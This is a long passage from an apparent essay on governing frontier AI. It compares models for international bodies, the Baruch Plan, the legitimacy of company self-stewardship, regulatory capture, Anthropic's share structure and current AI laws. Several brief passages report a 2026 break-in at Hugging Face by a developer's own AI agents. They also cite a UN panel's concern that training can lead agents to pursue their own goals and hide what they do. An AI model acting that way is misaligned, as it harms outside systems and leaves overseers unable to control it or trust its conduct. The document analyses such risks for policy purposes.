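| Job | Existing or past model | What the body could order |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Nothing |
| Spread access to AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Nothing, but it could withhold access |
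| Certify countries | International Civil Aviation Organization | Nothing directly, but members could shut out uncertified countries |
| Inspect developers | International Atomic Energy Agency | Access to sites and records |
| Build AI jointly | CERN, Intelsat | Its own project and, in some versions, a ban on all others |
| Delay superintelligence | Arms control treaties | Limits on how fast members develop AI |

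### A shared account of the evidence

Governments are unlikely to agree on rules if they disagree about the danger. On climate change, they rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). When Ho and colleagues wrote, its assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. AI now has two rough counterparts to the IPCC.

Britain commissioned the older one, the *International AI Safety Report*, after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026, with shorter updates between the two editions. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers who commented on the science. Although the report endorses no policy, Time magazine reported that the United States had withheld its support from the second edition.

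The UN General Assembly created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The UN's *FAQ* describes how it works:

1. Experts apply. More than 2,600 did so, from over 140 countries.
2. The Secretary-General recommends 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appoints them.
3. Members serve as individuals, disclose conflicts of interest and summarise existing research. UN officials cannot review or approve their findings.
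4. The panel presents a report each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member, and can publish short briefs at other times.

The panel cannot set rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. This exclusion is a large gap, because military advantage is one of the main reasons governments give for wanting to stay ahead in AI. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but the United States was one of two countries that voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

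The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it only when it is too late to act.

The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could cause a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In this case, all three had occurred in a real system. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic security practices had been overlooked, but was more worried that current training methods can lead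 agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

Two months is very fast for an international body. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments find a report more relevant when they help shape it, but they can also distort the science. Developing countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, while richer ones firmly opposed it. Almost everyone wanted the panel to be independent of big technology companies,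 yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The panel is also weak because it summarises existing research and no company has to show it anything. METR's staff could at least examine Anthropic's confidential data.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report's definition of AI describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. He points out that the same report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The September brief is better in this respect because it cites training methods and neglected security, both of which are developers' choices.

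The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts over 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. Participants agreed on little. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Participants also said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security. EJIL: Talk! found the most agreement on access to the technology. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

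### Access, and China's new organisation

Gavi, an international partnership, negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies so that poor countries can afford vaccines. Ho and colleagues imagine a similar body for AI. Governments and donors would pool money, the body would buy access to frontier developers' systems or pay for new ones, and local partners would adapt the systems to local languages and needs. The body could also require countries to adopt safety rules in exchange for access, which would give governments a reason to accept rules they might otherwise refuse.

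However, sharing AI also spreads its dangerous uses, so the body would have to tightly control its best systems, which would limit how much it could share. Access is of little use without electricity, trained staff and working institutions. At Geneva, many participants wanted help to develop and govern AI themselves, not just to use it.

China has made access central to its own proposal. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. China's president, Xi Jinping, presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the call of the Global South. The founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental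 AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

WAICO has a signed treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, but its founders make up only about 15% of the UN's members and don't include the United States. It may well help poorer countries get AI, since Chinese companies already give away capable open-weight models, but its published aims don't limit what those companies may build. An organisation that China hosts and leads is unlikely to reassure Americans, just as a US-led coalition would not reassure China.

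### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed giving international standards some force through trade. Their scheme has four parts:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards for how governments oversee civilian AI.
2. It examines governments, not individual companies, and certifies those that meet the standards.
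3. Certified countries ban imports of goods if anyone in an uncertified country supplied AI used to make them.
4. Certified countries also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones.

The organisation could not fine a developer or shut down a data centre. It would depend on governments wanting access to one another's markets. Ho and colleagues note a similar arrangement in aviation, where states keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. Many countries also follow the money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think it is in their interest.

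Certifying a government has an advantage over testing products at the border, because a certified government would also have to oversee models that developers never sell, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in.

The scheme would be good at stopping a developer from moving to a country with lax rules, but much less effective at disciplining the United States or China. A country whose offices and hospitals run on American models would hurt itself badly by banning them, and the US government would know that. Tracing the AI in a product is also difficult when programmers everywhere use it to write code, and anyone can download open-weight models without going through customs.

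Standards also take time to agree on, and Ho and colleagues point out that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. They suggest that a small group of frontier states could deal with urgent risks first and admit others later. That would be quicker, but latecomers may resent following rules they did not help write.

### Inspectors for data centres

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Since 1957 the IAEA has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries do not divert it to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.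 If the agency's board of 35 countries finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

In an AI version, governments would declare large data centres and inspectors would visit them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a threshold of training compute. Auditors would examine the models, security and management of developers that exceed it. National AI safety institutes, working together, could halt development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Several countries already have such institutes, so governments would not need to build a large agency from scratch.

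States may fear that inspectors will carry their secrets to rivals. Negotiators agreed, with difficulty, on inspections for chemical weapons, but the treaty against biological weapons still has none. Negotiators of an AI treaty with inspections would also have to settle the technical question of whether anyone could reliably check a data centre.

The nuclear comparison also fits poorly in several ways. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, whereas research keeps reducing the compute needed to train a model that poses a given level of danger. Within a few years, someone could train such a model at a site that inspectors had not considered worth visiting. Governments can also keep nearly everyone away from plutonium, while more than a billion people use AI.

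A political difference matters even more: an AI agency would have to restrain the leading countries, which the IAEA has never had the power to do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly an attempt to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep theirs for now and exempts them from the inspections that other members must accept. Those five countries can also veto any punishment in the Security Council.

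The comparison does favour AI in one way, because so few companies make the necessary chips that an agency could start by counting the chips as they left the factory. This would not work forever, because the cost of training is falling.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put its most dangerous technology under international control. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential adviser, reported on how to control atomic energy. It concluded that inspection alone would fail because, if every country ran its own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess which ones were secretly serving a weapons programme. The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, so that anyone else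 operating such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

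Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and then discuss how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto. On 1 July, with the talks barely under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

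The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs. It also expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the new authority. Historians still disagree about whether a better offer would have worked, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and had spies inside the American programme.

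An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who gives up what first. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, while American and Chinese developers are both near the frontier of AI. If Sacks is right about the size of the gap, the United States would give up a much smaller lead than it had then, and China would not have to accept permanent inferiority. This should make an agreement easier to reach, though a small gap also makes cheating more tempting.

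### Building it together

Hassabis and others have suggested a CERN for AI. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Each member has one vote on CERN's council, and richer members pay more. The laboratory publishes its results and does no military work.

Ho and colleagues propose a limited version, an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models for safety work. The project could not compel anyone to act. Companies might refuse to share their best models with it, and it might draw safety researchers away from the developers that most need them.

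An international lab modelled on CERN that built frontier models would be a much bigger undertaking than CERN itself. The hardware in the largest AI system of March 2025 cost more than CERN's budget for four years. Publishing all of the lab's results would also be reckless if they included a method for building something dangerous.

Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a single institution that alone could train models above a set amount of compute. Its members would ban such training elsewhere, monitor the necessary hardware, and bring leading experts together in one highly secure facility to build safe systems. Other researchers could still develop narrow AI tools. The reasoning resembles the Acheson committee's. Because any large training run outside the facility would be illegal, inspectors would not have to judge whether it was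 safe. The proposal does not address how to persuade governments to agree. Miotti of ControlAI co-wrote it.

Critics worry that MAGIC would create a single point of failure, since a theft, serious mistake or coup at its one facility could affect everyone. But in a race, any of several developers could cause a catastrophe. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%, so a single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. This comparison is too favorable to MAGIC because it ignores the chance that a rival developer might help contain another's failure. It also leaves out the danger that whoever controlled the facility would use it to rule everyone else.

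William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar offer a less familiar model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, founded in 1964, was an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer it to CERN or the Manhattan Project as a model because people will probably use AGI mostly for business, as they did satellites.

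Intelsat tied votes to investment. At the start, the United States had 61% of the votes, Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. Important decisions needed at least 73.5% of the votes, a threshold set at 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share.

| Countries in favour | Share of votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61% | Fails |
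| United States and Britain | 69.4% | Fails |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5% | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39% | Fails |

The United States could therefore block any important decision but could not impose one alone. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. The Americans accepted less control over time in return for a worldwide network that other countries helped pay for.

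In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill uses Intelsat, the international satellite organization, as a model. A small group of democracies would found the project, with the United States holding 52% of the votes, and would ban frontier training outside it. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. How well the 52% share would guard against dictatorship depends on the voting rule. The United States could decide everything alone under a simple majority, but under Intelsat's old rule it would need the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes.

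A government that had seized the data centres would not need to win a vote, so MacAskill also wants to divide control over the compute and the model weights. That protection is probably more important than the exact voting shares.

Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for bringing in a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and led the creation of a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two projects racing to build superintelligence might not coexist as peacefully as two satellite networks could, so a democratic Intelsat for AI would still need some agreement with China.

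### Plan A

Countries could also end a race through arms control, without a joint project. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal called "AI 2040: Plan A". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, at its simplest, as an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development, so that each could take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

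The plan works roughly like this:

1. The two countries agree to slow down, and check each other's large data centres and stocks of advanced chips.
2. Developers make their research public, so outsiders can see both the dangers and any attempt to get ahead.
3. Other companies and countries catch up to somewhere near the frontier.
4. Researchers use the extra years to solve alignment, and superintelligence follows once they have.

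The third step is unusual, because most safety plans try to keep powerful AI in few hands. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that Plan A is meant to prevent two disasters: humans losing control of AI, and a few executives or officials monopolising it. If many countries are close to the frontier, none can easily dominate the rest.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit further progress towards superintelligence, whereas Plan A would let AI keep improving under limits. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo expects even this slower path to transform the world, with economic output potentially doubling every year. A government might accept Plan A more readily than a halt lasting decades.

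Publishing the research is the most disputed part, because better training methods would also help anyone cheating with a small, hidden data centre. One reader in the discussion of *AI 2040* would instead let only carefully vetted people learn the most advanced methods. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would also restrict such research. Secrecy would make cheating harder for outsiders but easier for insiders who already know the methods. Whether publication or secrecy is worse depends on whether the main danger comes from the superpowers or from everyone else.

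Another reader replied that Plan A's designers expect the treaty to break down eventually. If so, the treaty's value depends on how much safer AI would be by then. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the scenario includes reliable lie detectors for both people and AI systems. These would make the treaty easier to enforce and much of alignment easier, so anyone who doubts they will be invented in time should be much less optimistic about the plan.

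### Speed and power

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares one central body for governing AI with a patchwork of smaller ones. A central body would have more political power and waste less effort. It could also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to attract many members while keeping its rules strict. If governments locked in a bad design, the result could be worse than the patchwork.

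The time it takes to set up an international institution is a serious problem if AI improves as fast as METR's findings suggest. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA was not established until July 1957. Cotra's naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence in less than a third of that time. But some institutions started much faster. Intelsat launched its first satellite within eight months of its founding because its members signed an interim agreement and left the hardest questions for later. Governments could do the same with AI by first agreeing to report accidents and share test results, then adding inspections when they can.

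The great powers pose a harder problem. Every country has a seat at the Global Dialogue, but it cannot issue binding orders. The council that Scher and colleagues propose could, but at first its only members would be the United States and China. A body with real power over frontier AI needs both countries to join, and they are unlikely to join one that can outvote them on matters they consider vital. Under a body they would accept, most of the people with a claim to be heard would still depend on decisions made in Washington and Beijing.

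Smaller countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. If these countries bargained together, they could ask for votes in a new institution in exchange for continued supply. Countries with nothing that the superpowers need would have to hope that these suppliers also bargained for them.

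## The case for public law over self-appointed stewards

An international body with real power over AI could take years to set up. Legislatures, courts and regulators already exist, and many critics of the AI companies would rather rely on those. These critics also distrust talk of stewardship, because it lets a company choose its own duties and then judge how well it has met them.

The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie used similar language in 1889, when he wrote that a rich man should act as "agent and trustee for his poorer brethren" because he could do more for them than they could do for themselves. Carnegie gave away most of his fortune and paid for more than 2,500 libraries. But in 1892 his company locked out the workers at its Homestead mill in Pennsylvania to break their union, and at least ten people died in the fighting that followed. The workers could not remove Carnegie as their trustee,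 and most American workers had no enforceable right to bargain with their employers until Congress passed a law in 1935.

### Who authorised them

Even if the people running AI companies mean well and know more about AI than any legislator, they lack the authority to decide how much danger everyone else should face, because nobody gave it to them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from knowing best the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a surgeon who correctly recommends an operation still needs the patient's consent.

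A developer that behaves well still lacks public authority. If Anthropic delays a dangerous model, the public is safer, but only for as long as Anthropic chooses. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) observes that talk of an AI "doomsday" is most pronounced inside the companies. Some of the people most worried about the danger are therefore deciding, largely in private, what to do about it.

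Companies do not normally need the public's permission to sell a product such as a phone, and anyone who dislikes the product can choose not to buy it. The argument from legitimacy therefore has little force against most of what a chatbot does. It applies to decisions whose consequences people cannot avoid, such as training a model that may break into other people's computers.

Law may also arrive too late. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than government could act, but that such a framework would not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies. So even legislators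 who have passed AI laws want the companies to act as stewards for now. Their statement could not, however, exempt the framework from federal antitrust law.

When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet 58% worried more that regulation would not go far enough, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Many people evidently want regulation from a government they doubt can regulate effectively. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that voters in a newer poll wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Distrust of government does not give companies its authority. Voters can at least replace a government, but they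 have no vote on OpenAI's board.

### Who gains from the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company may give up, leaving the larger one with one fewer competitor. Officials also come to depend on big companies for expertise, and may hope to work for them later.

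California and New York tried to avoid this by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. But a newcomer at the frontier needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, so compliance costs are unlikely to be what stops it.

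AI companies can also profit from warning about AI. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls the chief executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection, because they describe the danger as if they were only watching it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) sets Anthropic's claims about how much code Claude writes beside the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking on the stock market. A product that may soon build its own successor is frightening, but it may also attract investors. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned METR's study of the company's acceleration, and that METR has close ties to the industry. This does not discredit the study, but it is a good reason to want some evaluators the companies did not choose.

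In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to block than they are today. Hashim worries that a mild law would forestall a stronger one. This evidence of self-interest differs from the usual account of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks strict rules to shut out competitors.

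Self-interested warnings can still be true. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. Groups with no AI to sell have also asked for strict rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote to the Senate with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others, asking for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. If the companies' motives are suspect, that is a reason to have someone else write the rules through public law, not to leave AI unregulated.

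### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has done more than most companies to build its good intentions into its legal structure, so it makes a useful test. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public sets out who would control that decision. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the main holders:

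- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats (one of them empty), elects a majority of the board. Its single share pays it nothing.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold another single share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors.
- Holders of the ordinary shares on sale to the public have at most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares they own.
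- Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares with no vote.

The filing warns public investors that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote. Their votes would matter if a majority of the founders could not agree, because the founders' shares would then be voted in the same proportions as the public's. Investors can also sell their shares. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, holders of at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have neglected the required balance of interests. The people the company is supposed to benefit have no such right.

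Shareholders might punish a company that delayed a profitable model to make it safer, which is a good argument for keeping them weak. The founders' extra votes are meant to help insulate them from that pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing a say over the controlling share. The trust also checks the founders, because a majority of a board can normally dismiss the chief executive.

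The trust's own accountability is much weaker. Anthropic has bound itself to consider humanity's interests but has given the public no way to object. One trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve, a job for which the president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him, and in which he reported to Congress twice a year. As a trustee he answers to none of them, and under the trust's original design the trustees elect their own successors. In 2023 a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). If a similar rule survives the listing and counts the founders' share, nobody could use it without the founders' support.

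### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI needs special guardians. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They think its effects could be large but will come slowly, because companies must first build products around a new ability, reorganise their work and deal with regulators.

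That delay would give existing institutions time to adjust. A medical regulator could set rules for AI that diagnoses patients, and a bank supervisor could do the same for AI that approves loans. Courts could make careless companies pay for the harm they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against catastrophes, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

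Their 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal procedures, as an emergency order does. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in particular to relying on keeping dangerous AI in a few hands. Rivals can match frontier models within months, and AI has no ingredient as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. If a breakthrough made training cheap, a society with no other defence prepared would suffer badly.

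Resilience spreads the defences more widely. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps guard against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach has a weakness, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and the US government is not known for handling these well. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

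The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit this picture well. A developer's own agents did the damage, not a criminal misusing a product, and they did it before their most capable model had reached any customer, so slow adoption gave nobody time to adapt. But by Narayanan and Kapoor's own three signs, regulating AI development now looks fairly ordinary. The harm has happened, the developer was directly responsible for it, and Congress can respond by passing a statute. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues for legal rules of this kind and cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI experiments went wrong.

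In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework would hold until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In September he denied that Anthropic's latest figures showed that the company was close to an intelligence explosion, noting that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He also thought, however, that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could end human control. He called that loop a better target for regulation than compute or superintelligence.

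METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, which suggests that AI is speeding up research more than Narayanan expected. The estimate does not show that people are no longer involved in the research.

### What the law requires

Legislators have started with developers' own safety policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that the law should make frontier developers implement and publish safety frameworks. The main laws are these:

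| Law | Developers with the main duties | What they must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and assess the risks of using models internally | $1 million per violation |
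| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign.

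For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to influence its decisions, while California's largest fine of $1 million probably is not. California also mostly enforces promises that companies write for themselves. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, but it can replace the framework with a weaker one if it publishes the change and its reasons.

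The law also has a gap for accidents inside a company. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. California requires reports on the internal use of models, but treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state.

Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026, shortly before two members of Congress released a draft federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That draft could have overridden the state laws, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. By December, Congress had three proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare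 them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, limits on how fast abilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against outsiders |

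The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what happened at Hugging Face. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and the victim of a break-in could hold the developer liable. The Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its emergency powers to halt development would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

Khan also pointed out that the audits and tests for severe risks in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law depend on methods that nobody has developed yet, a problem that would also affect these bills. This need not prevent Congress from legislating. It made public companies undergo independent audits in the 1930s, before accountants had agreed on most of the standards that auditors use now. A statute could also restrain the government by setting a procedure for orders like the one that froze Anthropic's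 models in June.

### Countries with no vote

Laws made in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington give most of the world no say. In 2025 the United States and China together had more than 70% of global AI investment, 61% of AI talent and 80% of breakthrough research, according to the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*. A pact among American companies would exclude every other country, and China has called their appeal for pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An agreement between the United States and China would still exclude nearly four-fifths of the world's population.

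Many of those people would not choose the governments of the United States or China, home to nearly all the frontier developers, to act for them. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

A country's own law may do little to protect it from AI built elsewhere. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) notes that no country has a law specific to superintelligence. Even a real British ban on building it would not protect Britons from a model trained in California.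 The EU has more influence, because developers will accept some rules to reach its 450 million potential customers, but a country with a small market, such as Malawi, does not have that influence.

Moral authority crosses borders more easily than law, but it is not legally binding. For example, no company or government has to follow Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which warned that AI must not erode human dignity, above all in war (recounted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*).

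Poorer countries can sometimes use their existing courts. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial there over the dismissal of content moderators, despite the company's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. But people can sue only after they have been harmed, and no court could compensate them for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

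## Does a careful developer at the frontier make AI safer?

Until laws or treaties bind them, companies decide how to build powerful AI. Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to build it by arguing that the company can make the overall risk lower than it would be without Anthropic. That is true only if someone else would build powerful AI anyway. Anthropic would also have to improve the outcome, either by building it first or by changing how its rivals behave, without speeding up development so much that the gain disappears.

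### If I don't do it, someone else will

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who has qualms about working on chemical and biological weapons but reasons that someone else would take the job. Glover judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that this excuse is sometimes sound. If an equally able scientist would do the work instead, refusing the job saves none of the weapons' victims. But he thought people use the excuse too readily because they overlook side effects. For example, a refusal may encourage other scientists to refuse.

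He also attacked the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm to every villager. Similarly, if five AI companies each bring superintelligence forward by three weeks, each can call its own contribution trivial, but safety researchers lose 15 weeks.

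In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither person made a difference, but together they killed him. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each say that the others will build superintelligence regardless, and each might be right, partly because the others reason the same way.

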